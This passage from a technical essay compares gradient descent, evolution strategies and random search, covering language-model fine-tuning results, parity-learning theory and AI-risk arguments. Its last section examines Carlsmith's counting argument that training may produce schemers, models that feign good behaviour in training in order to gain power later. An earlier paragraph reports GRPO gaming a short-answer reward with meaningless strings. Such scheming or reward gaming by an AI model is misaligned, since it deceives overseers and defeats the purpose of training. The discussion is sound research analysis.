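The result holds for any architecture, but it assumes that the loss is a fixed, smooth function of the weights and that mutations are small enough, which depends on the number of weights. Suppose the gradient has length 1 and the loss curves upward with curvature 1 in 10,000 directions. At σ = 0.0001, the slope typically changes the loss by 0.0001 in either direction and curvature adds 0.00005, so 31% of mutations lower the loss. At σ = 0.001, the slope typically changes it by 0.001 and curvature adds 0.005, so only about one mutation in 3.5 million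 lowers the loss, and strict selection accepts almost none.

### Which evolutionary results apply to SGD

The equivalence extends claims about one network changing by small mutations, such as how it moves down a slope or how long it stays in a valley, to gradient descent with uniform noise. Applying them to SGD requires a further argument, because SGD's noise comes from its batches and varies with direction. For ES, results at small σ apply to gradient descent if the population is large enough to average out most of the sampling noise.

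Whitelam and colleagues state that more complicated schemes, such as those with communicating populations or changing network structures, do not correspond to simple gradient descent. Crossover, which builds a child from the weights of two parents, also has no counterpart in gradient descent. Suppose two parents compute the same function but have their two hidden units in opposite order. A child that takes its first unit from one parent and its second from the other has two copies of one unit and lacks the other. Large mutations can jump over barriers that gradient descent with small steps would have to climb, and a diverse population can keep several solutions competing for many generations. Natural selection has all of these features, so the theorem does not show that natural selection works like SGD.

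Some conclusions about evolution reverse for gradient descent. Suppose a network has two identical modules of a hundred weights each, and its loss rises steeply but smoothly when they differ. A random mutation of ordinary size almost never changes both modules in the same way, so it raises the loss and selection rejects it. Gradient descent can change both modules together, because the penalty for differing has zero slope when they are identical. This requires very small steps, and evolution could do the same with sufficiently small mutations.

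### From control tasks to language models

In 2017, Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI scaled evolution strategies (ES) up to deep networks and found that ES was competitive with reinforcement learning on control tasks and games. The same year, Xingwen Zhang, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley used ES to train an image classifier with about three million weights. They found, as Qiu and colleagues summarize it, that ES can approximate SGD's performance when the population is large enough. These experiments used populations of thousands or more, which suggested that ES would be hopeless for models with billions of weights.

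Qiu and colleagues nevertheless fine-tuned all the weights of language models with a population of only 30. Their main task was Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, given 100, 50, 6 and 3, it can reach 950 with 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. They compared ES with two gradient-based reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO. GRPO samples several answers to each question, scores them, and uses gradients to make the above-average answers more likely. All methods used the same number of scored examples. The table gives accuracy for five of the seven models.

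| Model | Before training | Best PPO or GRPO result | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7% | 14.8% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

The size of this advantage is doubtful. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used the same ES implementation but a different version of GRPO. They report 56.4% for GRPO and 53.0% for ES on Countdown, using the Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. Their GRPO result is more than 40 points higher than the earlier study's, so differences in implementation, settings or evaluation matter more here than the choice between ES and gradients.

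Qiu and colleagues also rewarded a 7-billion-weight Qwen model for short answers, without checking whether the answers were right. GRPO sometimes learned to output short strings of meaningless symbols unless the reward included a penalty for departing from the original model. ES reached similar rewards without the penalty and without learning to output such strings. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a model that exploits the reward usually has few high-scoring neighbours, so smoothing removes its advantage. Smoothing would not help if most of the neighbours exploited the reward too, because the exploit's average score would stay high.

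GRPO also differs from SGD on a fixed loss. It learns from answers that the model generates during training, and the comparisons described here generally pair it with Adam-like optimizers. A difference between ES and GRPO could therefore come from the reward, the sampling, the optimizer or the use of gradients.

### Similar accuracy with very different weights

In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (April 2026), Hoy, Wang and Pan compared the weights that the two methods produce. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has about four billion weights, on 200 examples from each of four tasks.

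| Task | Before training | GRPO | ES, 100 updates | ES, 300 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5% | 74.5% | 75.1% | 78.6% |
| Mathematics | 61.8% | 68.8% | 72.4% | 74.0% |
| Chemistry | 63.4% | 74.9% | 68.1% | 76.5% |
| Yes-or-no reading questions | 83.7% | 86.6% | 87.2% | 88.1% |

After training on Countdown, ES had moved the weights a distance of 87.28 from where they started, while GRPO had moved them 1.00. About 88% of the weights barely changed under GRPO, compared with 4% under ES. The two weight changes were nearly perpendicular.

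A random walk explains most of the distance. In a direction that doesn't affect the score, ES receives no useful signal but still adds the average of N random numbers at every update. With step size α, T updates and d weights, the expected squared distance is

α²Td/N.

For α = 0.00075, T = 100, N = 30 and d = 4 billion, the formula gives a distance of 87, almost exactly what Hoy and colleagues measured. After training on all four tasks in turn, T is 400 and the formula gives 173. The measured distance was 173.00.

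In the two-weight regression example, the spread along the fitting line came entirely from the random starting weights. In fine-tuning, every run starts from the same pretrained weights, so gradient descent produces no spread in directions that don't matter, while ES adds some at every update. C is therefore enormous when the bounded-ratio test is applied to weights, though it could still be small when the test is applied to functions, if moving in these directions really doesn't change the function.

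Hoy and colleagues found no drop in accuracy along the straight line between the final ES and GRPO weights, so on the trained tasks both solutions lie in the same connected region of high accuracy. But the methods affected other abilities differently. After training on all four tasks, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with ES but rose to 78.3% with GRPO. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, ES gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. Matching accuracy on the training task therefore doesn't show that two optimizers have learned the same function.

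### The dispute over forgetting

Abdi and colleagues reported in January 2026 that ES causes models to forget. They trained the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model on Countdown and tested it on HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday reasoning. With ES, Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 updates, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling, to about 10% below its best value. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. They attributed the forgetting to the size and density of the ES weight changes. The random-walk formula fits this timing, because the weights keep drifting after the model has learned the task.

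*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) disputes the explanation. In four models, ES moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO, but performance on tasks outside the training set mostly held up. The researchers suspect that the earlier models overfitted a small training set, and note that the earlier evidence came from one model, one training task and one outside benchmark. When they reset most of the changed weights to their original values, keeping only the largest changes, accuracy on the target task stayed roughly the same. This suggests that much of the drift has little effect on that task, but doesn't show that it is harmless on other tasks.

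*Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies* (Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues, 2026) describes the losses as drift that often reverses during training, and finds that reinforcement learning can cause it too. For supervised fine-tuning, *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) found that the learning rate and batch size can greatly change how much a model forgets, even when gains on the new task are similar. The same may be true of ES. In the experiments of Hoy and colleagues, 300 ES updates per task clearly damaged earlier abilities, while 100 mostly preserved them in the Qwen model.

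But fewer updates did not always prevent forgetting. A Llama model with three billion weights, trained in the same way with ES, reached 37.4% accuracy on Countdown and then fell to 20.3% as it learned the other three tasks. With GRPO, its accuracy rose from 37.8% to 40.3%. This was a single run. *Continual Evolution Strategies in Control Tasks* (2026) also found forgetting under ES in simulated robots trained on one task after another, and greatly reduced it by continuing to test candidates on the old tasks.

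### Broader coverage of solutions

Models trained with ES and GRPO also differ in pass@k, the chance of getting at least one correct answer in k attempts. Suppose one model always solves the first of two problems and never the second, while another solves each problem 40% of the time. With one attempt per problem, the first model is better, at 50% against 40%. With ten attempts, the first model still solves half the problems, but the second model solves each with probability 1 − 0.6^10, or 99.4%.

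*Beyond the Best Guess*, published in August 2026 by the laboratory that developed the ES fine-tuning method, compared pass@k for models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, ES usually overtook reinforcement learning when models had two or more attempts. The Qwen2.5 models without fine-tuning also overtook their reinforcement-learning versions after enough attempts, but never the ES versions.

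The study also counted the problems that a model solved only after training (gained) or only before it (lost). On a set of olympiad problems, the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5-Math model gained 56 and lost 15 with ES, and gained 33 and lost 49 with reinforcement learning. However, the training was not matched for this model or the larger ones, because their reinforcement-learning versions were public models that other groups had trained.

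Ba and colleagues, a separate group, matched the amount of computation and found a similar pattern. They trained three models on GSM8K and averaged the results over six benchmarks.

| Model | Attempts | Before training | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 1 | 41.0% | 42.9% | 41.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 32 | 80.2% | 79.9% | 80.9% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 1 | 44.1% | 47.1% | 45.9% |
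| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 32 | 78.6% | 77.0% | 80.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 1 | 60.1% | 61.0% | 59.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 32 | 83.0% | 81.5% | 83.1% |

GRPO did better with one attempt, and ES did better with 32. But on the largest model, ES slightly lowered single-attempt accuracy and produced a negligible gain with 32 attempts. A method that changes the model less can preserve coverage more easily.

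The scoring rule may explain part of the difference. In the implementation by Qiu and colleagues, each perturbed model is scored only on its most likely answer. Once that answer is correct, ES gets no further reward for making it more probable. GRPO samples its answers, so it can keep raising the probability of correct ones until nearly every sample is right. If this is the reason, GRPO's narrower coverage comes from how it uses rewards, and SGD on an ordinary loss would not necessarily have it.

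### Better parents from worse offspring

In November 2026, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues showed in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* that ES can improve a model even when none of the perturbed models is better than their parent. The success of ES with 30 perturbations had suggested that some of them might be. The team fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on Countdown and small Sudoku puzzles, using 800 problems per task and σ = 0.001. At first, many of the perturbed models beat their parent. Partway through training almost none did, yet the parent kept improving. The same thing happened with another language model and with a 60,000-weight image classifier trained from random weights.

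In the example with 10,000 curved directions, curvature adds about 0.005 to the loss of every offspring at σ = 0.001, far more than the slope typically subtracts. But random vectors in so many dimensions have almost the same length, so this increase is nearly the same for all the offspring. Subtracting the average score removes it, and the remaining differences show which perturbations pointed downhill.

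Averaging then makes the update much safer than any single perturbation. With N = 30 and α = 0.0005, the update lowers the loss by about 0.0005 through the slope and raises it by only 0.00004 through curvature, so the parent improves even though practically every offspring is worse than the parent. Selection can use the same information if it picks the best of the 30 perturbations and shrinks it to the length of the averaged update. This lowers the loss by about 0.00019 through the slope, a little over a third as much as averaging does. When Dailey and colleagues tried selection with this shrinking step on Sudoku, the model improved but did clearly worse than with averaging.

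Smaller perturbations produced better offspring but slower learning. At σ = 0.0001, many offspring beat the parent, but their scores differed mostly because of small irregularities in how the score changes with the weights. Larger perturbations made the effect of the slope easier to detect.

In Dailey and colleagues' mathematical model of evolution strategies (ES), the expected update points along the gradient, so noisy gradient ascent describes ES well, although they call it a new optimization paradigm distinct from gradient descent. With seven billion weights and a population of 30, noise makes each update move about 15,000 times as far in other directions as along the gradient. ES still works only because most of those directions have little effect on the score.

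This also helps explain why the population can be so small. Once averaging has made the curvature penalty negligible, more perturbations barely improve an update. The number needed still depends on the task. In *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cho and Han note that one perturbation can be enough when the reward is a continuous measure of the model's loss, but about 30 are often needed when the reward is simply right or wrong. They attribute most of the difference to how the reward is designed and normalized.

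### Random search around pretrained weights

Before fine-tuning begins, useful weight perturbations can be common enough for random search to find them. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added Gaussian noise to the weights of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They defined the solution density δ(m) as the probability that a perturbation improves the score on a task by at least m, and found that this density rose steadily with model size.

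Most of the improved models were specialists. A perturbation that helped with arithmetic might hurt chemistry, and this specialization increased with model size. Gan and Isola reproduced the effect in a small network that predicts the next value of a curve. Useful perturbations were common after the network had trained on many kinds of curve, but not when it had random weights. After training only on straight lines, it already predicted lines almost perfectly, and perturbations produced little variety.

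This led to a method called RandOpt, which draws thousands of perturbations around the pretrained weights, scores each on a small training set, keeps the best 50 or so, and combines their answers by vote. It never updates the pretrained weights, so all the draws can run in parallel. With 2,000 draws, RandOpt brought a 7-billion-weight OLMo model to 70% accuracy on Countdown in 3.2 minutes on a cluster of 200 processors. With equal training computation, it matched or beat PPO, GRPO and ES in most tests.

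Part of that success comes from voting. The best single perturbation did much worse than the group of 50, and PPO, GRPO and ES also improved with voting over 50 answers. Another part comes from formatting. For a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on GSM8K, RandOpt gained 19.0 percentage points by putting correct answers in the required format and 12.3 points by solving problems the original model got wrong.

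Dailey and colleagues' results suggest why this search has limits. Perturbing the original model left the average reward about the same but spread out the individual rewards, so some draws were better. After 100 ES updates, larger perturbations consistently lowered the average. ES could continue from there by averaging, but there were far fewer better neighbours for a search to find. Gan and Isola also saw diminishing returns from more draws and from larger models.

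Random search around pretrained weights starts from what gradient descent learned from an enormous amount of text, whereas random search from scratch samples from a distribution that contains no information about language or the task. RandOpt stayed near zero accuracy when it started from untrained networks, at every size tested, and it also failed on a small pretrained model, GPT-2. Its success around other pretrained weights therefore doesn't show that random search could replace SGD in pretraining.

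Some of the theory of guess and check carries over to this setting. If the fine-tuning examples were not used in pretraining, the perturbations are independent of them, so a union bound applies. With 5,000 draws and 500 examples, there is a 95% chance that every perturbed model's measured accuracy is within 11 percentage points of its true accuracy. The bound doesn't cover ES or GRPO in the same way, because their later candidates depend on the examples.

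If the n candidates are small random perturbations of pretrained weights, choosing the best one still makes any particular network at most n times as likely as it would be under a single draw. This limit is useful only against faults that are rare near the pretrained weights. If the pretrained model has a fault that small perturbations don't remove, nearly every candidate will have it.

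## What each method can learn with limited computation

A guarantee about how much data a method needs can be useless when computation time is limited. Guess and check can need few examples but an enormous number of draws, and theorems about how much data the Bayesian learner needs don't count the computation required to weigh every candidate. Parity functions show how large the gap between the data and the computation needed can be, for both SGD and random search.

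### The parity problem

A parity function outputs whether the number of ones among k of its n input bits is odd or even. The learner sees random bit strings with the correct answers and has to work out which k bits matter.

A wrong subset of bits gives the right answer on exactly half of all inputs, so it fits all m random examples with probability 2^-m. With n = 50 and k = 3 there are 19,600 subsets, and after 21 examples the chance that any wrong one fits them all is below 1%. With k = 10 there are about 10^10 subsets, and 40 examples are enough for the same bound. In general, a learner that can check every subset needs about k log n examples.

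Finding the right subset is much harder. Random guessing takes 19,600 tries on average for k = 3 and about 10^10 for k = 10. At a million tries per second, the first search takes 0.02 seconds and the second takes about three hours. For 10 bits out of 1,000, 85 examples are still enough to determine the answer, but guessing at the same rate would take more than eight billion years.

Random search over network weights has the same problem. A ReLU network with 11 hidden units can compute the parity of 10 bits out of 50. The bound of Buzaglo and colleagues implies that about 43,000 examples are enough for guess and check over networks with 1,000 hidden units and 16 suitable values per weight to reach 90% accuracy with 98% confidence. But the same argument only guarantees that the search will end within roughly 10^1880 draws. If SGD memorized those examples and did no better than chance on new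 inputs, it would always return functions that guess and check returns at most 2% of the time, so C in the bounded-ratio test would be at least 50.

An algorithm designed for parities can take a shortcut by treating each example as a linear equation, modulo 2, whose unknowns indicate which bits are in the subset. With 50 bits and 57 examples, Gaussian elimination almost always finds the subset immediately. A few wrong labels make this method fail, and cryptographers have built several schemes on the conjecture that no comparably fast method exists for noisy parities.

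### Why gradients carry so little signal

A guess that includes two of the three hidden bits is right half the time, the same as a guess that includes none, so a learner that improves step by step gets no signal from a partly correct guess.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, turn this into a bound on the gradient. Write labels as y = ±1, and let g(x) be the derivative of the network's output f(x) with respect to its weights. Under squared error, the average gradient is

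E[(f(x) − y) g(x)].

Only the term E[y g(x)] depends on the target. Different parities are uncorrelated, so the squared correlations of g with all M candidate parities add up to at most G², the mean squared length of g. The squared length of the target's contribution, averaged over the candidates, is therefore at most G²/M. The contribution is typically no longer than about G/140 for 3 bits out of 50, and about G/100,000 for 10 bits. A batch of B examples estimates the gradient with a random error of roughly G/√B, so the error hides the target's contribution until B approaches M.

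The bound holds for any architecture and any weights chosen without knowledge of the target. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer to learn parities of random subsets of d bits. The network was wide enough to compute every parity, but at around d = 30 its accuracy stayed at chance for as long as they trained it.

Such failures can occur without bad local minima. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) studies a tree-shaped model in which no spurious minimum of the relevant kind blocks the path to the parity of all n bits. The path runs downhill, but it can be so flat that gradient descent has trouble following it.

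### What SGD achieves on parities

SGD can still learn small parities. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained 15 kinds of network on parities of k = 2, 3 or 4 bits out of n = 10, 20 or 30, with fresh examples at every step. For every combination of network, problem and batch size, there was at least one learning rate at which 20% or more of the runs reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps. The number of steps needed to learn the parity grew roughly as n to a power proportional to k, though faster for larger n. Accuracy usually stayed near chance for most of the run and then jumped.

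The timing of this sudden success doesn't fit random search, even though it looks like a lucky guess. If each step were an independent guess, about 5% of runs would succeed within the first 5% of the average time. Barak and colleagues saw none succeed that early in a million runs. The time to success also depended mainly on the starting weights and hardly at all on which random batches followed.

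They explain the progress with a single ReLU unit whose weights all start at 1, trained with the loss −y f(x). Each input bit is +1 or −1, and y is the product of the k hidden bits. The initial gradient for weight i is −E[y xᵢ], counting only inputs whose bits have a positive sum. If bit i is hidden, multiplying by xᵢ cancels it from y and leaves a product of k − 1 bits. If bit i is not hidden, the result is a product of k + 1 bits, which is less strongly correlated with the sign of the sum. For k = 4 and n = 51, the average gradient has size 0.0011 for a hidden bit and 0.00007 for any other.

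The difference is systematic, so SGD can amplify the hidden bits long before its accuracy improves. But the difference is only 0.0011, and the noise in an average over B examples is about 0.7/√B, so it takes around 400,000 examples to shrink the noise to that size. There are 249,900 subsets of four bits, so in this example SGD needs about as many examples as random guessing needs tries.

For even k, Barak and colleagues prove that SGD can train a two-layer ReLU network of width around 2^k to learn a parity of k out of n bits with low error, given suitable starting weights and a batch size that grows roughly as n^k. For small batches, their proof covers only a special architecture. They also found that SGD with weight decay could first overfit a fixed training set much smaller than n^k and then learn the parity after many passes over it, so more computation can replace some of the data.

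### Learning from noisy averages

Michael Kearns introduced statistical-query (SQ) learning in the 1990s to study algorithms that tolerate noise. The learner chooses a function φ(x, y) with values between −1 and 1. It receives a number within some tolerance τ of the average of φ over the data distribution, but no individual examples. The error can be anything within the tolerance, including the least helpful value.

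Under these rules, parities are hard for any algorithm. A query's squared correlations with all the candidate parities add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² of those correlations can exceed τ in size. For every other parity, the learner can receive the same uninformative answer. With τ = 0.1, each query rules out at most 100 subsets, so the search can take about 196 queries if the parity uses 3 of 50 bits and about 100 million if it uses 10. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the use of averages, which can miss exact constraints in individual examples. Gaussian elimination needs those constraints, which noisy averages hide.

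Each coordinate of a mini-batch gradient is also an average over examples, so researchers often use statistical query (SQ) limits to predict what SGD can learn. The SQ model connects SGD to evolution too.

### Valiant's model of evolution

In the computer scientist Leslie Valiant's model, an organism is a function r that gives a yes-or-no response, coded as ±1, to every condition x it might meet. An ideal function f gives the best response, and the organism's fitness is its correlation with f, E[r(x) f(x)]. In each generation, a mutation algorithm proposes variants, and their fitness is estimated from a limited number of experiences. Selection then picks a variant that is noticeably better or, if there is none, one that is about as good. A class of functions is evolvable if this process gets close to any ideal function in the class with resources that grow only polynomially with the problem's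 size.

*Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) recounts Vitaly Feldman's 2008 proof that a class of functions is evolvable exactly when correlational statistical queries are enough to learn it. In a correlational query, the learner asks only for the average of φ(x) f(x), the correlation between some function φ and the target f. Any evolvable class can be learned this way because selection depends on f only through each variant's correlation with it.

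For the other direction, Feldman shows that a learner can replace correlational queries with yes-or-no queries about whether a correlation exceeds a threshold. Evolution can evaluate each of these by testing a mutant that contains a small amount of φ. If the correlation is high enough, the mutant is fitter and takes over, which records a "yes" in the organism. Later steps of the learning algorithm can use this record to determine the next mutation. *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010) extends the equivalence to ideal functions that change slowly.

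The link to gradient descent is the term E[y g(x)] in the squared-error gradient, which amounts to one correlational query per weight. If the input distribution is known, the rest of the gradient can be computed without labels. So some evolutionary process in Valiant's sense can learn whatever gradient descent can learn efficiently from coarse estimates of this gradient. Both fail on parities. Valiant observed that parities are not evolvable even when all inputs are equally likely (Kanade, 2011, *Computational Bottlenecks for Evolvability*).

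The theorem concerns what is possible with polynomial resources, and the mutation algorithm can be any efficient program designed for the class. So it does not imply that ordinary random mutation is as fast as gradient descent, or that the two find the same functions. The match also depends on knowing the input distribution. Kanade cites Feldman's proof that evolution cannot learn linear separators when it must work for every distribution. Gradient descent on the logistic loss, however, separates any linearly separable dataset. The measure of fitness matters too. *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability* (Feldman, 2010) gives many new evolutionary algorithms by using squared error instead of correlation.

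### When SGD escapes the limit

Real mini-batches contain information that an SQ learner never receives. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) proves that whether SGD can use this information depends on the batch size b and the precision ρ of the gradients. The paper's version of SGD clips each example's gradient to between −1 and 1 in every coordinate, averages over the batch, and rounds the result to a multiple of ρ.

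| Condition | What SGD can learn efficiently |
|---|---|
| bρ < 1/8 | Anything that any efficient algorithm can learn from examples |
| bρ² > K log(Tp/δ) | Only what statistical queries can learn |

Here T is the number of steps, p is the number of weights, δ is the allowed loss of accuracy, and K is a constant.

SGD can recover exact counts if the rounding is fine enough. Suppose a batch contains 100 examples and each contributes 0 or 1 to some coordinate of the gradient. The average is a multiple of 0.01, so the number of examples that contributed 1 can be recovered exactly if the error is below 0.005. The network can count how many examples begin with a given string of bits, lengthen the string until only one example matches, and then read out that example in full. It can store enough examples in its weights and then run Gaussian elimination on them. However, if the rounding is much coarser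 than the sampling noise, the batch average gives no more information than a statistical query would.

With ρ = 1/1024, SGD has full power at batch sizes below 128. For a network with a million weights trained for 100,000 steps, with δ = 0.01, the SQ limit is certain to apply only at batch sizes above about 31 million × K. Many practical batch sizes fall between these two thresholds, where the theorem doesn't determine what SGD can learn.

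To reach full power, SGD also needs a network built for the purpose. Abbe and colleagues use an unusual activation function and starting weights that make SGD carry out the steps of another algorithm. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) gives an earlier construction in which SGD with small batches learns parities in polynomial time from carefully chosen starting weights that do not depend on the hidden subset. Neither result is evidence that an ordinary network would discover Gaussian elimination during training.

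For ordinary networks, SQ limits are only a rule of thumb, and they can be too pessimistic. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) gives the example of a label that copies one of d input bits. SGD on a simple, sparsely connected network finds the bit in a number of steps proportional to log d. An SQ learner needs at least τ²d/2 queries to find it reliably, which is 5,000 for a million bits and τ = 0.1. The bound is so high because it allows for the worst possible errors, whereas the noise in SGD comes from random examples.

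Barzilai and Shamir also prove a limit for plain SGD without assuming any artificial noise. Their target is sin(u·x), a continuous relative of parity, where the inputs x are Gaussian and u is an unknown vector of length √d. They train two-layer networks on one fresh example at a time, with small steps and the loss −y f(x). The average gradient is so weak that the weights move almost like a random walk and hardly align with u. Unless the network is enormously wide, the loss stays almost unchanged for at least exp(d^(1/3)) steps with high probability. For d = 1,000,000, that is about 10^43 steps.

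This proof assumes fresh examples, but for some other targets, reusing examples can greatly reduce the number needed. To learn a polynomial of a single hidden direction, plain one-pass SGD can need a number of examples that grows as a high power of d. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) shows that taking two gradient steps on each batch can reduce this to a number proportional to d, with a suitable activation function and training procedure. The first step moves the weights by an amount that depends on the label, so the second gradient contains nonlinear functions of the label, which a single correlational query cannot measure.

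### Mini-batch SGD and random features

A random-feature model draws a set of functions at random, keeps them fixed, and learns only how to combine them linearly. One example is a random network in which only the last layer is trained. In *The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent*, Karchmer and Malach (2025) prove that such models can approximate most of what mini-batch SGD can learn under every input distribution.

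Suppose SGD reaches a squared-error loss of at most 0.1 for every target in some class and every input distribution, with batches large enough relative to its precision c for the SQ limit to apply. Then, for any probability distribution over the targets, there is a distribution of random features such that, for almost all targets, some linear combination of the features is accurate under any given input distribution. The number of features needed is at most polynomial in Tp/c², where T is again the number of steps and p the number of weights.

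The proof first uses Abbe and colleagues' theorem to turn SGD into an SQ learner. If an SQ learner succeeds on the whole class under every distribution, the class cannot contain many nearly uncorrelated functions. The SQ dimension is the largest number of such functions in the class, and here it is at most about Tp/c². Karchmer and Malach show that when this dimension is small, a single random feature has a reasonable chance of predicting the target slightly better than a coin flip. Boosting, a standard way of combining weak predictors, then turns many such features into an accurate predictor.

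The polynomial has a high degree, with the number of features growing as the SQ dimension to the power 24.01. Even for 1,000 steps, 1,000 weights and c = 0.1, Tp/c² is 10^8, and the bound on the number of features is about 10^192, ignoring constants. The theorem also needs the limit on precision, because with fine enough gradients, SGD could learn parities under every distribution by running Gaussian elimination, and random features would need exponentially many functions to match it.

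Karchmer and Malach see the result mainly as a limit on SGD, not as a reason to replace it with random features. The theorem applies only if SGD succeeds on every input distribution, including ones chosen to make it fail. In practice, SGD only has to work on the data at hand, which may contain clues that a worst-case distribution would lack.

Parities become easier to learn when the inputs are unbalanced. Suppose each input is +1 with probability 0.75 and −1 otherwise, so its mean is 0.5. With three hidden bits, the average of y(xᵢ − 0.5) is 0.5² − 0.5⁴ = 0.19 if bit i is hidden and zero if it isn't. An average over a thousand examples has an error of about 0.03, so the hidden bits are easy to identify. When +1 and −1 are equally likely, the corresponding average is zero for every bit.

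SGD can change a network's features to focus on the input bits that matter, which a model with fixed features cannot do. *Wavelet-Based Parity Detection Revisited* (2025) cites a proof by Amit Daniely and Eran Malach that, under certain input distributions, gradient training of two-layer networks learns sparse parities in cases where fixed features are inefficient.

A model with fixed features may need many features or large weights to fit every parity, even on balanced inputs. Barak and colleagues give a bound for the hinge loss, under which a constant output of zero has a loss of 1. The bound applies when the feature vector has length at most 1 on every input. To get the loss down to 0.5 on every 3-bit parity of 50 bits, the number of features times the squared length of their weight vector must be at least 4,900. For 10-bit parities, it must be at least 2.6 billion. A single unit with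 a sine activation can represent any of these parities, and in Barak and colleagues' experiments SGD successfully trained such a unit on the small cases.

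## AI risk arguments that treat training as random search

Some arguments about AI risk rely on counting the models of each kind that would do well in training to predict which kind training will produce. Others use natural selection, or picking the best of many random samples, as a stand-in for gradient descent. Each of these arguments replaces SGD with a simpler optimizer at some step, and it can fail there even if the rest of the argument is right.

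### The counting argument for scheming

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines whether advanced models, which it calls schemers, might behave well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. Suppose developers reward a model for the gold coins it collects during an episode, the stretch of activity that training scores as a unit. A model that wants gold coins within the episode will get a high reward, and so will one that wants the reward itself. A schemer might want as many postage stamps as possible over the next thousand years, but it collects the coins anyway because training would otherwise change its goal.

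The counting argument has four steps:

1. A model that is not a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to get a high reward.
2. A schemer can get a high reward with a very wide range of long-term goals, provided that playing along in training really does serve them.
3. So, among models that get a high reward, there are more schemers than non-schemers.
4. So, other things being equal, SGD will probably produce a schemer.

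The last step of the argument assumes that training works like random search. Greater numbers make schemers more likely only if training picks among the high-reward models more or less evenly. Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and doubts it because it needs that assumption. If Bob's town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, the count is some evidence that he had Chinese food for dinner, but much weaker evidence if he may prefer Mexican food. SGD might likewise favour one class of models as a whole.

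Carlsmith also shows how quickly selection could overcome a large majority of schemer-like goals. He imagines 2^100 of them for every other goal. If each step of gradient descent cuts the remaining possibilities at least in half, a hundred steps are enough to cancel that ratio, and a very large training run may take more than a million. But this works only if the steps remove schemer-like goals and spare the rest. A step that halves both groups leaves the ratio at 2^100. If both groups get the same reward, the selection would have to come from something else, such as the extra reasoning that a schemer has to do.

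Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming and still get a high reward, so without a good reason to expect otherwise, scheming deserves substantial probability. He estimates about a 25% chance of scheming if developers use standard methods and long real-world tasks to train a model that is goal-directed, understands its own situation and is somewhat more capable than humans.

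### The same argument predicts overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, apply the same reasoning to whether SGD produces a network that generalizes or one that overfits, a question with a known answer. A network that generalizes must compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do almost anything on new inputs. There are more ways to overfit, so by this reasoning SGD should produce a network that overfits.

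Their example is adding two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so after training on 992 pairs, about 10^430,096,561 functions fit the training data. Roughly 1 in 10^185,000,000 of these functions gives the correct sum for more than half of the remaining pairs. Networks do learn addition from examples, which would be practically impossible if SGD chose uniformly at random among these functions.

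The architecture can also overfit. Belrose and Pope point to "poisoned" networks, like the one described earlier, that do no better than chance on new data. These networks often lie close in weight space to the ones SGD finds.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when nothing is known to favour any of them. The principle gives different answers depending on how one divides up the possibilities. For a die, one could count the six faces or the continuous range of orientations, but giving every orientation equal probability would wrongly predict that the die usually comes to rest on a corner. They also reject the hazy argument, because the "ways" it counts are even less well defined. They put the probability of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

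Carlsmith replied that a failed prediction about overfitting need not discredit the hazy argument. If Bob's town also has a thousand cinemas and a hundred golf courses, and Bob turns out to have spent Saturday playing golf, we learn that he likes golf but little about where he ate. To count against scheming, the evidence about overfitting would have to show that SGD favours some property that schemers lack. Simplicity is an obvious candidate, but schemers might have it too.

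### From counting to weighing

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who has long argued that schemers are a likely result of training, objected that the overfitting argument is mathematically flawed because it counts functions instead of the different ways of implementing them. A great many programs, for example, compute the same straight line through the training points.

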